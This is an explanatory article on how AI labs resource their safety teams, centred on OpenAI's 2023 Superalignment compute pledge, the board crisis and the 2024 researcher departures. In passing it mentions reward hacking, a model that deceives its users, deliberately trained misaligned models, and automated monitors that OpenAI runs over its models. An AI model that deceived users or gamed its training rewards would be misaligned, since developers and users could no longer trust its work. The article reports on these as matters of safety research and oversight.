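# Safety team resources and departures attributed to product pressure at AI labs

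## What safety teams at AI labs do and what they need

AI labs are the companies, or divisions of companies, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, and the model-building arms of Meta and Microsoft. Most employ safety teams, whose main job is to study, test for or reduce harm from the company's own models. Since 2023 several labs have dissolved or merged such teams, and researchers have resigned, saying that their employers put products or a race with rivals ahead of safety. Whether they were right depends partly on what a safety team needs to do its job, since a company can keep a team but leave it unable to do much.

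### Kinds of safety work

Labs divide safety work among teams in different ways and reorganize them often, but the jobs are fairly stable. In an update on its voluntary commitments for that year's AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) listed a preparedness team that forecasts and measures catastrophic risks, research teams for safety and alignment, and platform safety teams that write usage policies, monitor how people use the models and act against abuse. Anthropic's public goals under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover security, alignment, safeguards and policy.

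Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. One persistent problem is reward hacking, where a model scores well in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Much of this research is not tied to a launch date and may only be useful for models that do not exist yet, so it is easy to postpone. It can still disrupt a release. If researchers find that a nearly finished model deceives its users, the company has to retrain it, restrict it, or release it and admit the fault in the system card, the safety report that a lab publishes with a model.

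Dangerous-capability testing is more closely tied to release schedules. Testers try to find out whether a model could carry out, or seriously help with, harms such as cyberattacks or weapons development. The company's published safety framework sets out which safeguards the results require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three tracked areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It counts as "Critical" if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

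In outline, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a model before launch and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The committee can accept the results or ask for a "deep dive", which may mean attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies or an assessment by an outside evaluator. After a High finding, OpenAI cannot release the model until the safeguards are good enough. After a Critical finding, it has committed to halting further development until it has specified safeguards to match. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after testing an upcoming model called Astra, it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity.

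Safeguards staff build the protections around a released product. At Anthropic, these include automated filters that block dangerous requests, special access for vetted users, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters. A launch may have to wait for the filters or go ahead with some features switched off. The work continues for as long as customers use the model.

Policy and preparedness staff write the thresholds, describe how harms might occur, and decide which rules apply to which release. OpenAI applies its framework to every frontier model it plans to release, but to an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. Staff have to judge which kind of release a new version is, and their decision can determine whether the product waits for tests. Some of this work is now also subject to law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier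 Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### People, compute, time and authority

A safety team can run short of people, and product teams often want the same people it needs. Salib (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team until May 2024, also co-invented the training method that made chatbots useful. Raw headcounts can mislead. Suppose a lab grows from 600 people to 3,000 in three years, while its safety team grows from 30 to 60. The company could truthfully say that the team has doubled, but a researcher complaining of neglect could truthfully say that the lab's safety share (the part of its staff, money or compute that goes to safety work) has fallen from 5% to 2% of staff.

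Compute is the processing power, mostly on specialised chips, that labs use to train, run and study models. Safety researchers need a lot of it to run experiments on large models. For example, if they suspect that a large model has learned to cheat on the tasks used to grade it during training, they might look for the cause by retraining several copies under slightly different scoring rules, running each copy through thousands of tasks and searching the output for cheating. A small model would take less compute to study, but it may be too weak to discover the cheats at all. While the experiment runs, other teams in the company can't use those chips to train its next model or answer customers.

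Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model in which one stock of compute is split among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking extra safety compute from customers gives them less service but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays the next advance. In the baseline case, starting safety research early using compute taken from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption, not a measurement, so the useful part of the result is that extra safety compute always comes out of someone else's allocation. That is why a promise of a fixed amount, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give the Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, mattered so much to the people who received it.

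Routine monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over its most capable models during training and internal use. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a trained model to produce output. This figure is unrelated to the 20% pledged in 2023 and covers only the monitoring of existing models, with no research included.

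The third need is time before release. Teams can't test a near-final model until it exists, so testing comes at the end of the schedule, and every earlier delay leaves less time for it. Faster release cycles make this worse. OpenAI cited its faster launches as a reason to rely on automated tests that can keep up, with periodic deep dives to check that those tests still measure the right thing. This may be a sensible way to save time, or it may make testing less thorough, depending on how often the deep dives happen and what they find. A lab can also choose to make time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold while it tightened security and monitoring.

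Safety teams also need the authority to delay a product, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives the researchers who run the tests a veto. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides. Under the company's framework, the group has no ability to "filibuster", and leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and controls the resources for the whole process. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust are informed afterwards, but they must explicitly approve the decision when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily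 on the risks that other developers' models already pose. The officer's duties include ensuring that safety work gets sufficient resources.

Meeting one of these needs rarely makes up for neglecting another. Authority to stop a launch is little use to a team that has had only four days to look for problems, and plenty of compute does not help if nobody has to act on the findings. Labs know that safety work meets internal resistance. Anthropic publishes safety goals partly to force itself to staff and fund work that it says can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Product pressure here means pressure to ship or earn sooner, whether it comes from rivals, investors or the company's own managers.

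### Two explanations

The competition explanation is the view that rivalry between labs reduces safety investment at all of them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the standard account. One company cuts its spending on safety, security and impact assessment to move faster. Its rivals then expect to finish lower in the race, so they cut too, and the process can continue until winning brings little net benefit, even if nobody is careless or dishonest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural support, since participants who were losing a simulated race chose the unsafe option more readily, although a simulated race is very different from running a company with customers and regulators. Anthropic similarly argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections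 would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's earlier policy had committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Theory does not make this decline inevitable, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems among the things that can alter the outcome, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a high enough risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing.

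The governance explanation attributes the episodes to the leaders, boards and structures of particular companies. Labs with the same rivals may treat their safety teams quite differently because different people make the decisions and answer to different people for them. Salib read the 2024 departures from OpenAI largely in this way, as the sequel to the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, after which the safety-minded directors left instead. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. *What could be more topical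 on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Anthropic's board and trust as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. If the governance explanation is right, trouble should follow particular companies rather than appear wherever labs race, as the competition explanation predicts. Both can be true if competition creates the pressure and governance determines how much of it reaches the safety team.

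### Kinds of evidence

Much of the public record consists of statements by named people, who stake their reputations on what they say and often describe events they saw. Leike's complaint in 2024 that his team had struggled for compute is good evidence about his team, but it included no figures, and one team's budget shows little about the whole company. Executives who reply know more about the company as a whole, but they have an obvious interest in how it is judged.

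Anonymous sources can describe things that would get a named employee fired, but readers cannot judge who is talking. *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. That is a lot of sources for a news story, but readers still cannot tell what fraction of the staff "many" refers to, or whether any of the sources work on safety.

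Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, and the other side's lawyers can cross-examine them. But those lawyers choose their questions, usually to win a dispute about money or control, so what a safety team lacked may come up only in passing. A witness may also be recalling a meeting from years earlier.

Company documents are the best source for what a lab promised and when, but they are weaker evidence of what it did. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise the safety results it publishes. Anthropic redacts too, though it undertakes to disclose that each redaction exists. The intended reader also affects what a document emphasises. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Anthropic's filing, written for investors, plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety; a document for regulators or recruits might lean the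 other way. Admissions deserve more weight than assurances. For example, OpenAI had little to gain by inventing its August 2026 statement that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

Counts of safety staff, spending or chips are hard to compare across labs because labs don't count the same things. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully is both alignment work and product improvement. Counting teams is even less reliable, because a reorganisation can abolish a team and keep its work, or keep the team's name and lose its people. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the reported end of one such team, but that does not by itself show whether the team's work continued.

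People who leave and then speak are also not a random sample of staff. Salib argued for listening to them anyway, because someone who thinks AI is deadly dangerous and works at a leading lab is in an excellent position to do something about it, so their decision to quit is informative. But it reveals little about colleagues who had the same worries and judged that they could do more by staying. There are such colleagues. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt within their own companies, and International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google joining public campaigns to influence policy. Silence is just as hard to interpret. Some people leave quietly because they have no complaint, others because they hold shares in the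 company or want to work in the industry again, and some because they signed a contract that forbids criticism. Anthropic now promises not to use such clauses to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public.

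## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the 20% compute pledge

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and disbanded it in May 2024. At launch, it promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to the problem. People who worked on or with the team later said that it got a small fraction of that. Complaints about neglected safety work are usually hard to check because there is no earlier written record of what the researchers were supposed to get. OpenAI put its promise in writing, and the dispute has been over what the promise meant and how much compute the team received.

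### The July 2023 announcement

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, set out the plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They believed that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. One of the main ways of aligning chatbots at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people rate highly. This only works while people can tell good answers from bad ones, so Sutskever and Leike expected it to fail for a system whose work no human could reliably evaluate. They wrote that they had no solution yet and gave themselves four years to find one. Success would include convincing other machine learning and safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that the problem was solved.

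Sutskever and Leike wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then run it on vast amounts of compute to help align stronger systems. They would first develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge, using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems and studying how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't. They would then validate the resulting model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their methods caught the worst cases. The plan required a lot of compute, both for these steps and for running the AI system that would eventually do most of the research in place of people.

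Sutskever and Leike opened the announcement by saying that OpenAI was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", and later committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment. The 20% therefore referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, regardless of what it acquired later. They did not explain whether "secured" included chips ordered but not yet received, or how much compute would come in each year. They called the new team the company's chief bet in basic research on the problem but expected many other teams to contribute, and they did not say how much of the pledged compute would go to the new team.

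Leike seems to have thought the pledge was generous. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted his tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount", which omits the pledge's limit to compute already secured. He added that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one. The company was therefore partly expanding an existing group.

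The announcement also helped OpenAI keep its researchers, according to Leike, who called it "a pretty effective retention tool" in a 2026 New Yorker article about Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow and Marantz put the potential value of the pledged compute at more than a billion dollars. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reproduced the passage in *OpenAI #16*. It also describes how Altman talked of endowing a prize before he came to favor an in-house team in the spring of 2023.

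### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, gave the fullest early account of how the team got its compute, based on half a dozen anonymous people familiar with its work. OpenAI gave its research teams compute through a regular budget, which it reassessed every quarter. Teams starting new projects between budget meetings could request "flex" compute, meaning extra capacity on the company's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team's regular budget was far below the promised level and that senior managers routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

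On this account, OpenAI never set the 20% aside. The team had to get its chips through the ordinary budget, which would have gone through 16 rounds over four years. In any round, managers might have had a training run or a product that needed the same chips sooner, so the team could end up far short without anyone deciding to abandon the pledge.

The team still produced research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model, standing in for humans, supervised a stronger one. The experiments tested whether the strong model would learn to do the task well or just copy its supervisor's mistakes. Kahn described them as successful, but a source told him that the lack of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. The loss is hard to judge because outsiders can only read the papers the team finished.

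### The November 2023 board crisis

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire Altman and told him the news. The directors claimed that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, an explanation Fortune (2023) called somewhat cryptic. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that safety was central to the firing, according to a second Fortune (2023) article. They said Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how quickly to commercialise AI products and how to reduce harm to the public.

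OpenAI's staff rebelled against Altman's firing. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported the following Monday that Sutskever deeply regretted his role and was threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever and several other directors who had taken part in the firing left the board.

Some of the people involved in Altman's removal testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman, said there was no single cause. Fortune (2026) quoted her describing a "pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives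 against one another. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that Sutskever had been considering action against Altman for at least a year before the vote. He testified that he later changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. The jury found for OpenAI, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported, but it ruled only on Musk's claims, not on whether the board had good reason to fire Altman.

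Some of the complaints against Altman concerned safety, mostly that directors felt they could not get straight answers about it. According to the New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes, the alleged deceptions included misleading statements about safety requirements. In one incident, an employee asked a director, Tasha McCauley, whether she knew about "the breach" in India, where Microsoft had launched an early version of ChatGPT before finishing a mandatory safety review. Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing the board.

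In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman attributed the crisis to interpersonal tensions that the company had not dealt with early enough, and saw no direct causal link to the sudden success of ChatGPT. He is not neutral, since he lost his seat as chairman in the same vote, but his account matches the directors' sworn testimony that trust between a few people had broken down. Bloomberg's anonymous sources put much more weight on commercial speed. The crisis is therefore better evidence of governance problems at OpenAI than of product pressure, though a board that cannot find out which safety reviews took place is poorly placed to resist such pressure.

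Its effect on the Superalignment team is easier to trace. Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI, although he did not formally leave for another six months. According to some reports, he co-led the team remotely during that time, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and did not direct it. They also said he had been the only team member with enough influence in the company to argue successfully for its compute.

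Five of Kahn's sources said that the compute problems got worse after the crisis. One disputed this, saying that the team had had these problems from the start. Both accounts could be true, but the cause of the shortage depends on when it began. If it began only after November, it looks like the result of a power struggle that the team's co-leader lost. If it began in July, OpenAI was failing to supply the compute even while its chief scientist sat on the board and co-led the team, and the crisis can at most have made the shortage worse.

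### The resignations and the end of the team

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024. In his post, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, he made no complaint, called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that it would build AI that was safe and beneficial. When Musk's lawyers questioned him in October 2025, he said he had left because he had "a big new vision", according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. That vision became a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Bloomberg that people like Sutskever had wanted significant resources for safety, while people interested in profit, like Altman, had not. However, Hinton did not work at OpenAI, and Sutskever does not blame products for his exit in his own public explanations.

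On Friday 17 May, Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted his best-known line: "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI was carrying an enormous responsibility on behalf of humanity and was long overdue in taking the implications of human-level AI seriously. He ended by urging his former colleagues to bring about the cultural change he thought the company needed.

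Leike's complaint about compute was more limited. He wrote that over the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind", had sometimes struggled for compute, and had found it harder and harder to do its research. "Sometimes" and "the past few months" suggest an intermittent shortage that had recently worsened, which is closer to what five of Kahn's sources described than to the sixth's account of trouble from the beginning. Leike did not mention the 20% in the lines Kahn quoted. He also did not present compute as his only reason for leaving, since he disagreed with the company about its priorities and more chips would not have resolved that.

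OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them within the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), it described the change as a closer integration of their work with its other research, which it said had begun "weeks ago". If so, the company was already winding up the team before the team's leaders announced that they were leaving, and the reorganisation may have partly caused their resignations. Gizmodo (2024), citing Wired, reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models. Some observers, including Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw merit in moving the researchers into the wider research division, though Holmes agreed that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

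Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasised rigorous testing, world-class security and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models already in development and less theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. That differs from the work Sutskever and Leike had described ten months earlier, for which OpenAI had promised 20% of its compute. It may still be a reasonable research strategy, since nobody can experiment on a system that does not exist yet.

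### How much compute the team received

Kahn's sources gave no exact figure in 2024, but they all said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. Two years later, Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that the team had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. One researcher on the team said most of this was on the company's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. Tech Brew also reported the 1% to 2% figure.

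The age of the chips could matter as much as the share. If the team had 2% of OpenAI's chips, and each did a third as much work per hour as a newer one, the team would have had less than 1% of the company's computing capacity. This correction doesn't apply if the four people were already counting capacity, but old hardware can still rule out experiments on the largest models. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this. In the passage that thezvi quotes, the denial comes directly after that claim, and it is unclear whether it also covers the figure of 1% to 2%.

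According to the same account, Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said that, at least one senior executive understood the pledge to require a large share of the company's compute and did not expect the company to meet it. That would be consistent with the flex refusals and make it less likely that the shortage was an oversight.

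The figure of 1% to 2% is best taken as an estimate by well-placed people. The New Yorker's four anonymous sources may overlap with Fortune's six, so they do not necessarily add independent support. All of them were close to the team and may have shared its grievances, and some of those who spoke to Kahn also feared for their jobs or for shares they had already earned. The sources would have known fairly well how much compute their own team could use, but they probably knew less about OpenAI's total, on which any percentage depends. It is hard to imagine that the true figure was 20%, but the pledge did not necessarily require 20% in the first year.

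### What the 20% could have meant

According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never gave the team clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team did not know whether it would get 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. The pledge was unclear partly because "compute" can mean either a set of machines or an amount of work done on them. A lab that dedicates a fifth of its machines for four years gives up a fifth of its computing output every year, but a lab that dedicates a fifth of a fixed amount of work can spread it over the four years however it likes.

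If OpenAI spread a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023 evenly over four years, that compute would make up a shrinking share of the company's total as the total grew. As an illustration, treat the secured compute as a fixed amount of work, and assume that OpenAI's total compute equals that amount in the first year and then grows 2.5 times a year. Neither assumption comes from OpenAI. The pledged compute would then make up 5% of the company's total in the first year, 2% in the second, 0.8% in the third and 0.3% in the fourth.

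| Reading of the pledge (illustrative) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total, in stocks | Would 1–2% in year 1 break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all the company's compute, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5.1 | Yes |
| An amount equal to a fifth of the 2023 stock, every year | 20% | 8% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.8 | Yes |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock in total, spread evenly | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2 | Yes |
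| A fifth of the 2023 stock in total, mostly in the last year | 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.2 | No |

The most generous reading amounts to about 25 times as much as the least generous. The top row is what many people would understand by "20% of compute", but it leaves out the limit "secured to date". The other rows include that limit. In the bottom row, OpenAI supplies 1% of the secured compute in each of the first three years and the remaining 17% in the fourth. By then the company has grown so much that this 17% is only about 1% of its compute for the year.

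If the team had 1% to 2% in its first year, OpenAI fell short on every reading except the last. Under the even spread, the team got between a fifth and two-fifths of its due, assuming that all the compute was meant for the team. This result depends on the starting assumption. If OpenAI's compute in the first year was between 2.5 and 5 times the stock, an even spread would come to between 1% and 2%, and the team would have received its share. If "secured" included many chips that had not yet arrived, the team's share should have been more than 5%.

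This also limits what the 2024 reporting can show. Kahn's sources agreed that the team never had close to a fifth of the stock, but that would also be true if OpenAI had been supplying an even 5% a year. The case that the company fell behind under the less generous readings of its pledge rests on the later figure and the refused requests.

The sources describe a team that kept asking for compute and did not know how much OpenAI owed it. This suggests that OpenAI was not following a schedule that provided most of the compute late, because a company with such a schedule would normally have told the team when to expect more chips. A late start would have made some sense, since the plan was to build an automated researcher first and then run it on vast amounts of compute. However, the Superalignment team no longer existed by the time most of the compute would have been due under that schedule.

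### OpenAI's reply to the senators

In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2024), five US senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety", what steps it was taking to do so and, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was dedicating instead. They cited both the original announcement and Kahn's article in a footnote. Their wording was looser than the announcement's because it left out the limit to compute secured by July 2023 and referred to AI safety in general rather than superintelligence alignment.

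Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of the month that the company would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years, NDTV reported. He wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not one team. He still limited the pledge to compute OpenAI had already secured, but no longer specified a four-year period. Altman made the same claim on X, writing that, "as we said last july", OpenAI had committed "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". In these statements, neither man said how much of the 20% OpenAI had used by then.

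The announcement partly supports them. In it, Sutskever and Leike wrote in July 2023 that they expected many teams to contribute, from developing new methods to scaling them up to deployment. The text therefore doesn't promise the whole 20% to the Superalignment team, although its opening lines suggest this by mentioning the new team and the compute in the same sentence.

But Altman's version goes beyond the text too. The longer statement of the pledge assigns the 20% to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and in the same announcement OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with problems such as misuse, disinformation and bias. Filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT is safety work, but Sutskever and Leike did not say they needed the compute for it. The reading that best fits the whole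 announcement is that any team working on superintelligence alignment could use the promised compute, but that work on the safety of current products would not count.

On that reading, other teams could in principle have made up the difference. As an illustration, if the pledged compute were spread evenly, OpenAI would have had to devote 5% of its compute to superintelligence alignment in the first year. If the Superalignment team had 1% to 2%, other teams would have had to use another 3% to 4%, which is one and a half to four times as much as the group OpenAI had called its chief bet. Kahn's and The New Yorker's sources knew about one team's compute and could not necessarily rule this out. Kwon and Altman did not say it had happened, though that would have been the obvious answer to the senators. Murati's reported remark also counts against it, because she would have had no need to call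 the promise unrealistic if she thought other teams were using the promised compute.

### Later figures

OpenAI does not appear to have published any accounting of the 20% pledge since then. The published figures measure other things, such as the 20% monitoring overhead OpenAI reported in August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed what share of its total compute it now monitors, so outsiders cannot convert that overhead into a share of the company's resources. In his Stratechery interview, Brockman said of Astra that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but gave no number.

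OpenAI might count this monitoring towards the pledge under the company-wide reading it adopted in 2024, and if so, it may not need much monitoring to meet the literal terms. The pledge's four years end in July 2027, and in the illustrative case the whole pledge equals about 1.3% of the company's compute in the final year. Monitoring that adds 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers would use that much in a year if it covered about 6.4% of OpenAI's compute. The growth assumed in the illustrative case is plausible for a company that, according to Brockman, trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI could therefore still meet the pledge's literal terms, though years late for the researchers who were refused chips in 2023 and 2024, and possibly with work they would not have recognised as theirs.

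The New Yorker's reporters also asked to interview OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, the prevention of catastrophes that could end humanity. A representative seemed confused and replied, "That’s not, like, a thing." One representative's reply is weak evidence of what a large company's researchers are doing, and OpenAI still employs people who work on alignment. To show whether it kept the pledge, OpenAI would have to disclose how much compute it had secured in July 2023, how much it has used for superintelligence alignment each year since, and which projects it counted.

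## The 2024 departures from OpenAI and what the leavers said

The people who left OpenAI in 2024 gave more varied reasons than Leike's line about "shiny products", which became the usual explanation for the departures. One of the most senior said he was not leaving over a lack of support for alignment research. What former staff said in public also depended on when they left, because until late May 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements threatened them with large financial losses if they criticized the company.

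### Seven leavers

William Saunders, a researcher on the Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 after three years at OpenAI. That summer he said in a podcast interview that the company was putting new products first and that he had not wanted to end up working for the Titanic of AI. In September he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own. OpenAI was set up to build AGI, which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

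Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, quit in April 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he had resigned in protest after losing confidence in the company. In an interview that August, reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he described a plan from 2022 under which AI companies would evaluate the long-term risks of AGI, commit to responses if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and offer the results as a template for legislation. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, he called it "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. He had begun to think about leaving before the board crisis of November 2023, and the removal of three directors who focused on AGI safety convinced him to go. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

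John Schulman, the co-founder who took over alignment research after Leike left, announced in August 2024 that he was moving to Anthropic. He wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research. He left Anthropic about six months later for Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

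Miles Brundage, Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, left in October, mainly because he wanted more independence. Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety, left in November after almost seven years, writing that she was ready to reset and explore something new. She later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab.

Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, also left in November but did not announce it until January 2025. He wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him and that no lab had a solution to alignment. He mainly argued that even a lab that wants to be careful faces rivals who can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to speed up. This is close to the competition explanation, though he did not describe any decision at OpenAI that rivals had forced. He went on to write and do research independently.

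Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher on Brundage's team, left at the end of November. She told colleagues that, with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she could not see a place to continue her work. She also said some of the past year's changes had unsettled her. According to the Foresight Institute's *Rosie Campbell*, she is now managing director of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have moral status.

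| Leaver | Role at OpenAI | Left in 2024 | Main reason given | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | Superalignment researcher | February | Product priority; distrust of leaders | Public advocacy |
| Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April | Distrust of leaders | AI Futures Project |
| Schulman | Co-founder, head of alignment research | August | Other: hands-on alignment work | Anthropic |
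| Brundage | Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness | October | Independence | AI policy nonprofit |
| Weng | Vice president of research and safety | November | Other: something new | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Adler | Safety researcher | November | Other: fear of an industry-wide race | Independent research and writing |
| Campbell | AGI Readiness policy researcher | November | Other: end of her team; later also product priority | Eleos AI Research |

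Besides Leike, only Saunders clearly blamed products at the time. Campbell made the same complaint on the witness stand in 2026, under questioning by Musk's lawyers. The categories also overlap, since a researcher may distrust a company's leaders because of the products they chose to ship. Still, Kokotajlo's main complaints were about who controlled OpenAI and what its staff could publish, and those problems could arise at a company with no rivals.

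### Brundage and the AGI Readiness team

Brundage had worked at OpenAI for more than six years. His teams started its programme of testing by outside experts and led work on its first several system cards. By 2024 he was advising executives and the board on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were ready to handle increasingly capable AI.

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave several reasons for leaving, which he said he could not rank. He had no time for some research he thought important, and OpenAI's prominence and the number of people reviewing what it put out made it hard for him to publish on the topics he cared about. He wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased, since people reasonably doubt policy ideas that come from a company with money at stake. He had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to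 do.

Fortune (2024) reported that, according to Brundage, OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. Brundage himself put it more mildly. He thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but he said that for him "the constraints have become too much".

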